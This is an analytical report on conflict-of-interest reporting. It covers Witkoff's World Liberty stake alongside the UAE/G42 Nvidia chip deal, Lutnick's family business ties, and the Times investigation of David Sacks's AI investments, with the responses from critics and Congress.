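The story's best-documented claims are about who held which position. A G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, was also World Liberty's "chief strategic adviser" from January 2025, according to his LinkedIn profile and three people familiar with the matter. He was therefore helping the Trumps and Witkoffs run their business while the Emirates were negotiating for chips for G42. Witkoff's financial disclosure showed that he still had an interest in World Liberty in August, three months after the company had said he was fully divesting. The White House said he was still divesting.

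The evidence about what Witkoff did is weaker. Two people said he told senior officials that it was vital to finish the chip deal before Trump's trip to the Middle East. In text messages the reporters reviewed, a G42 executive praised Witkoff and said a company official was seeking his help with the Commerce Department. The messages suggest that G42 thought of him as a friend, but they don't show that he did anything. The White House denied that the executive had asked for his help and said Witkoff had not taken part in the chip talks.

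The Emiratis also wanted TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, to build a factory in their country. Three people with direct knowledge said that Witkoff initially resisted, arguing at a meeting in the spring that it was the wrong time to push for the factory, but that he and Sacks supported it in the following months. A White House official said Witkoff was not in those meetings. The final agreement did not include approval for the factory.

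Many of the story's more than 75 interviewees spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell which of them had lost the argument over chips and resented it. But they had good reason to stay anonymous. In July 2026 FBI agents waited outside Lipton's house to serve him with a subpoena about a different story, on the security of the plane Qatar had given Trump. The Justice Department withdrew the subpoenas to him and four colleagues after the Times challenged them in court, as Gross (2026) recounts in *How Trump made an estimated $2.2 billion*.

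The reporters found no explicit quid pro quo. The White House called the crypto transaction "totally unrelated to any government business", and World Liberty also denied any connection. G42 said it was committed to safeguards that keep American technology out of the wrong hands.

Lipton's method partly explains why the story is persuasive but doesn't settle whether the $2 billion influenced the agreement. In an August 2026 interview on Fresh Air, carried by Iowa Public Radio (2026), he said that he starts each investigation with a day-by-day chronology linked to original documents, and that to some extent the chronology becomes the story. This helps him find overlaps and avoid factual errors, but it can't reveal motives. Trump wanted an announcement for his trip, Nvidia wanted customers, and Sacks had a policy argument that didn't depend on World Liberty. Together these could have produced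 much the same agreement without the $2 billion.

But the ethics case against Witkoff doesn't require a quid pro quo. The rule against working on matters that could benefit relatives exists because outsiders can rarely prove why an official did something. If the anonymous accounts of his lobbying are accurate, he had a serious problem under that rule even if he thought the chip deal was good for the country.

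### The Emirati stake and the chip exports

The Commerce Department authorized the first large sale to G42 in November 2025. It covered 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, about a third of what the May agreement had set aside for G42 each year.

On January 31, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported a much closer financial tie than the one Lipton and his colleagues had found. According to the Senate Banking Democrats' summary of its reporting, Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for half a billion dollars four days before Trump's inauguration. At least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Edelman and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, joined World Liberty's board.

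If the Journal is right, Sheikh Tahnoon had already agreed to buy nearly half of World Liberty when his investment firm, MGX, brought it business by using USD1. That would give MGX an ordinary commercial reason for picking an untested coin, a reason its statement to the Times did not mention. It would also mean that the sheikh and the president's family were business partners throughout the chip talks. The company's ownership was hard to follow from outside. In April 2025 Lipton had reported, from World Liberty's website, that a Trump entity owned 60 percent. That stake and the sheikh's 49 percent add up to more than 100 percent, so either the website was out of date or the shares changed hands some time after the signing.

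The Senate Democrats' report lists ten decisions since the inauguration that helped the Emirates, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The report is partisan, and some of its examples are weaker than others. The administration repealed Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports, but that helped many other countries too. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against Binance, but it was retreating from crypto cases in general. The 35,000 chips are a better example because the government approved them for G42 by name. The Democrats also cite a Financial Times report that American intelligence officials under Biden believed technology from G42 had helped China improve its missiles. If so, the officials who wanted guarantees in advance had good reason to.

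The first chips under the May 2025 agreement reached the Emirates in May 2026, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington, whom Middle East AI News cites in *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. On July 10, 2026, the administration allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips and servers without a license, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). These buyers no longer go through the licensing process, in which officials can examine a proposed sale and refuse it.

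The only Emirati companies on the approved list are G42, including its cloud business, and its affiliate Core42. Their status ends on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau gives notice otherwise, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status*. American companies operating in the country, including Amazon, Apple and Musk's AI company, xAI, also no longer need licenses, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. MGX did not get the same exemption, but the rule includes a promise to "favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving the firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's objections and her call for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

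The government gave mainly strategic reasons, citing the Emirates' help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 and decades of earlier cooperation against Iran. The Federal Register (2026) notice also ties the license-free chips to the May 2025 agreement. The war gave Washington a reason to reward the Emirates that did not exist when Lipton and his colleagues were reporting, which makes it even harder to tell how much the family business mattered. In late November IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) described renewed scrutiny of the stake's timing and the chip approvals that followed.

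### The Lutnick and Trump sons

Lutnick, whose department issued the July rule, was the subject of Lipton's November 2025 story on data centers. In the August 2026 interview, Lipton said the same overlap between Lutnick's job and the business of his family's firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, extended to mining and to nuclear power, which the administration is promoting partly because data centers need so much electricity.

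Lipton said that Lutnick "does not actually legally have a conflict of interest", since he had finished divesting, but that he appeared to have one on a scale perhaps never seen before in a commerce secretary. Cantor replied that it had worked in mining for years before Lutnick took office, which Lipton accepted. The White House and the Commerce Department denied any conflict.

His 2026 story with Paul Sonne about tungsten, a metal used in missiles, involved both families. Lutnick had urged the president of Kazakhstan to give a small American company the right to mine a huge deposit there. A business partner in the deal had turned to Lutnick's sons to raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump had invested in the mining company through a partnership before the agreement became public. When Gross asked whether this was a form of insider trading, Lipton said that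 would go further than his evidence.

He also told her that no Republican-controlled committee had opened an investigation into Trump's business operations. Democrats kept sending letters to the agencies and the White House but generally got no response.

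## What did the Times report about David Sacks, and how did people respond?

On November 30, 2025, the Times published a story about David Sacks headlined *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*. It was written by Cecilia Kang, Tripp Mickle, Ryan Mac, David Yaffe-Bellany and Theodore Schleifer, not by Eric Lipton. The reporters went through Sacks's financial disclosures and compared his investments with the policies he had worked on.

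The Times found that Sacks, directly or through his firm, Craft Ventures, still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also reported that he had pushed for freer chip exports, backed a stablecoin law that suited a company Craft partly owned, and planned an AI summit around "All-In", the podcast he hosts with three other investors. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that "this conflict of interest narrative is false" and that the job had cost him money.

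### How the Times got to 449

One of Sacks's ethics waivers labeled only 11 of the remaining holdings as "A.I. Interests". The reporters added 438 companies that the filings list as software or hardware but that promote AI products or services on their websites. Forty-one of the 449 companies have AI in their names, such as Resemble.AI and CrewAI. The waiver lists Palantir, the data analysis company, as "software as a service", but Palantir advertises "A.I.-Powered Automation for Every Decision".

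The argument over whether Sacks had got rid of his AI holdings is largely about what counts as an AI company. The White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99 percent of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict-of-interest concern. That figure and the 449 can both be correct if the White House didn't think most of the 438 raised such a concern. Hoffman said the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, had decided that Sacks should sell his holdings in some types of AI company but not others.

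Neither way of sorting the companies is very good. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work for the Federal Government* pointed out that nearly every tech start-up now presents itself as an AI company, so a count based on websites will include some whose AI is mostly marketing. The White House's labels were likely to go out of date, because it wrote in the waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way" but predicted that many would. Sacks therefore kept stakes in companies that might become part of the AI industry, which it was his job to help grow.

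The number of investments doesn't show how much money was involved, since a hundred small stakes could matter less to Sacks than one large one. The public filings, which rely on what he reported, don't give the value of the stakes he kept or the dates when he sold the assets he had promised to sell. Outsiders therefore can't check whether he still owned shares in Meta or Amazon while he worked on a policy that affected them. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said he stayed out of any matter that could affect his finances until he had sold the holding or received a waiver.

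The reporters acknowledge that these gaps make it hard to tell whether Sacks has profited from his government service, but the headline makes a stronger claim.

### Chips, stablecoins and the summit

Sacks first met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, after joining the administration, and the two became close in the spring of 2025, according to three people familiar with them. In White House meetings, Sacks repeated Huang's argument that the best way to beat China was to spread American technology around the world. He worked to remove Biden-era limits on foreign chip sales and helped negotiate the Emirati agreement, from which analysts thought Nvidia could make as much as $200 billion. Sacks also argued that the remaining ban on selling directly to China helped Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. In July, he and Huang made that argument to Trump in the Oval Office, and before the meeting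 ended, Trump cleared Nvidia to sell its chips to China.

Hoffman said Sacks had formed his views by talking to many people, not just Huang, and that none of his holdings had benefited from the Emirati deal. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign sales was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The reporters don't say that Sacks owned Nvidia shares, but they argue that spreading Nvidia's chips expands the AI industry and so helps the AI companies he has invested in. That link is weak because American start-ups need the same chips and could lose out if more chips went abroad. The chip reporting is better evidence that Sacks overrode colleagues' security concerns than that he enriched himself.

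BitGo is a stronger example. The company works with stablecoin issuers, and Craft owned 7.8 percent of it, worth more than $130 million at its 2023 valuation. Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, a bill to regulate stablecoins, on television and worked to get it through Congress. After it passed in July 2025, BitGo said its service "fit perfectly" with the new rules, and in September it filed to sell shares to the public. Hoffman said the law "contained no specific benefit for BitGo". That may be right, but a company can profit from a law that gives it no special treatment. On the other hand, Congress made the decision to pass the act, and Craft also invests other people's money, so only part of any gain would go to Sacks.

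Gizmodo preferred the example of Anduril, a drone maker in which Sacks has a stake and whose rise Lipton had covered. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped draft, promoted making autonomous drones and other AI products for the Pentagon. Two months later, Anduril announced a $159 million Army contract for night vision goggles with AI. But the reporters offer no evidence that Sacks had anything to do with the contract. Anduril said it had a relationship with the Army before the plan came out and had won because its founder, Palmer Luckey, is the world's best designer of virtual reality headsets. Hoffman called including military AI in the plan an "obvious idea."

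In a smaller case, a start-up may have benefited from its connection to Sacks. Vultron, which makes AI software for government contractors, announced $22 million in funding in July and highlighted the contribution of Craft, "co-founded by White House A.I. adviser David Sacks". Its chief executive, Mac Liu, said Vultron had secured the money before Sacks took the White House job and mentioned him because "he's a big name in A.I."

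That same month Trump presented the Action Plan at a Washington forum full of technology executives and signed orders to speed up the industry. Sacks had originally wanted "All-In" to host the event. In a proposal seen by the Times, the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for a private reception and other events at a summit "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators". Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, did not want the administration to seem to endorse the podcast and called for a co-host, according to two people who knew about the summit. Sacks brought in the Hill and Valley Forum, which runs an annual conference for tech and government officials.

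Hoffman said that "All-In" lost money on the summit and that "no V.I.P. reception occurred". Both statements describe how the event turned out, and neither explains why a government official's podcast was asking companies for money in connection with an appearance by the president.

Sacks's government work may have helped him most directly through the podcast. Cabinet secretaries gave it long interviews, and the Times estimated that ticket sales for its annual conference rose from about $15 million to $21 million. Hoffman said Sacks had given up revenue tied to AI and crypto, such as sponsorships, but could share in sales of tickets and of a $1,200 "All-In" tequila. The reporters didn't establish how much he received, or how much of the growth came from his White House role.

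### The lawyers' letter

On the day the story came out, Sacks posted a long complaint on X about the "NYT's hoax factory", along with a four-page letter from the defamation law firm Clare Locke to the Times's general counsel. The lawyers had sent the letter before the article was published, though TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* presented it as an attack on the published version. Protos' *David Sacks sends silly legal threat to the New York Times* quotes their demands that the Times "abandon its article" and reconsider "the claims it intends to publish". According to Gizmodo (2025), the lawyers were answering questions that the reporters had sent to Sacks.

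Sacks's lawyers were partly rebutting claims that never ran. They complained about a dinner between Sacks and Huang, which never happened and which the Times had already removed from the story. They disputed a suggestion that Sacks had gone for a time without an ethics letter on AI, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of interest claims* (2025), and said some claims about his influence were "completely made up". The published story doesn't mention the dinner or a missing ethics letter, and it doesn't accuse Sacks of steering a contract.

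Other parts of the letter do address what the Times published. The lawyers said that Congress created the category of special government employee to bring in private-sector experts, and that Sacks had taken every step the ethics office found necessary. They also accused the Times of playing down similar or worse conflicts among Democrats with the same status, such as Anita Dunn, a former Biden adviser. If they're right about Dunn, their complaint about the newspaper is fair, but it doesn't lessen Sacks's conflicts.

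The lawyers warned that going ahead with the article would show "reckless disregard for the truth or subjective knowledge of falsity", which is close to what a public official has to prove to win a libel case in the United States. The threat to sue was therefore clear enough, although the passages quoted in the press don't announce a lawsuit. Sacks does not appear to have sued, although a few trade websites reported that he had.

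Sacks said five reporters spent five months looking for a conflict of interest, sending him "fact checks" along the way. He wrote that the newspaper made a new accusation whenever he disproved the last one, and he called the article a "nothing burger" made of anecdotes that didn't support the headline.

Gizmodo replied that asking about a claim and leaving it out once someone refutes it is how journalism works. That's a good answer about the dinner. Sacks has a better point about the headline, because the reporters could show that his policies might help his investments, but not that he had made money from those policies.

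A Times spokesperson told The Block that "our reporters do not have an agenda" and that they check their information with the people involved and publish what they confirm. The newspaper said it remained confident in the story.

### Does expertise require a stake in the industry?

Technology executives defended Sacks almost at once. The investor Marc Andreessen compared him to the private citizens who, he said, once served the government for a dollar a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Sacks "really understands AI". Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce and owns Time magazine, called the article "almost strategic sabotage". Benioff is a longtime friend of Sacks and has appeared on the podcast, according to TheWrap's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Slams NYT Over David Sacks Article*. Zach Witkoff, whose company's stablecoin deal was central to the story about the Emirati deals,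 also praised Sacks.

Most of them also stood to gain from the policies Sacks was promoting. Gavin Baker, an investor, accepted the reporters' premise that Sacks's policies help investors, but argued that they should, because America can't lead in AI "without American investors in AI doing well".

Dan Primack, a business reporter at Axios, also called the story a "nothingburger". He argued that Sacks was promoting views he had always held, and that an active venture capitalist can hardly avoid owning things that AI policy affects. If Sacks had always held those views, he is less likely to have adopted them for the money, but he would still have had a financial reason not to change his mind. Gizmodo answered the second argument by saying that nobody has to give this job to an active venture capitalist.

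Alyson Shontell, the editor of Fortune, made a fuller case for Sacks in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (2025). She recalled a 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money, and wondered whether readers would rather have someone like Hatch shaping AI policy. She thought Sacks, worth an estimated $2 billion, was unlikely to have come to Washington mainly to grift. He and his friends would naturally profit if he did the job well, she wrote, but competence was probably well worth that. Sacks told her that Washington's think tanks are full of people who "don't have a feel for how the technology industry really works".

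Sacks clearly knows more about start-ups than most officials do, and he would still have that knowledge if he sold his shares. Shontell's argument supports hiring people like Sacks more than it supports letting them keep hundreds of investments and go on working at their firms. Sacks had agreed to serve only if he could stay at Craft, so the government might have lost him by insisting that he leave. That would have been a real loss, though the government could surely have found other experienced people before resorting to Hatch. Shontell also called for "radical transparency", and filings that leave out values and sale dates fall well short of that.

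### Critics and Congress

Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign and asked Congress to investigate whether he had improperly benefited himself. Jon Golinger, who had written a report for the group on special government employees, wanted lawmakers to overhaul or abolish the category.

In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, the ethics expert who compared the waivers to an advance pardon, also said they lacked "rigorous objective ethics analysis". Sacks responded on his podcast that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. He added that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising holdings "at a substantial cost to my net worth".

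The story's harshest quotation came from Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, who said "the tech bros are out of control". He was more measured in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, saying that Sacks's judgment bothered him more than the conflicts of interest. Bannon wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence, so he would have opposed Sacks even without those conflicts.

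Some critics thought the Times had been too gentle. The emptywheel blog post *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) called the article "a bit of a squish". The article left out Sacks's loud campaign for a government rescue when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, which the post described as the most important clue to what he would do if the AI boom collapsed. Sacks has since written that "there will be no federal bailout for AI".

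Democrats in Congress had been asking about Sacks for months. In a May 2025 letter to the ethics office, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that he had not answered her March questions about his crypto investments. On September 17, two days after the Emirati deals story, she and Representative Melanie Stansbury led six other lawmakers in a new inquiry into how long he had been in the job.

A special government employee may work no more than 130 days in any 365, or about two and a half days a week. According to the letter, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), Sacks would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft had said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days when he did government work. But the ethics office counts any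 day with more than trivial work, wherever it happens. The lawmakers therefore asked for a list of the days he had worked, and asked whether he had taken meetings or answered emails for the White House while in California.

Warren and Stansbury had also introduced a bill that would have made Sacks's financial disclosure public and required the ethics office to approve his waivers before the White House issued them, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025). Sacks said the office had approved his waivers.

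### Sacks after the White House

Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto czar on March 26, 2026, saying that his time as a special government employee was up, Reuters reported. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he had not served the 130 days allowed consecutively. He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. Taylor (2026) noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major tech companies.

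Sacks kept much of his influence. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) described him in September as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump. Earlier in the year, Trump had weakened a plan for 90-day government reviews of new AI models after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long. Sacks had also endorsed a midterm election campaign of more than $100 million against candidates who favor tougher regulation.

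But Sacks no longer ran AI policy inside the White House. Wiles, who had stepped in over his summit, ran it for about eight months before leaving as chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. In September Trump announced a new AI czar position, and Chamath Palihapitiya, another host of "All-In", was among the people mentioned for it.

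The lawmakers' inquiry has had no public result, and Sacks left more than six months after it began. The Revolving Door Project, a group that opposed his appointment and his policies, says that special government employees largely keep count of their own days and that no mechanism exists to remove one who stays too long.
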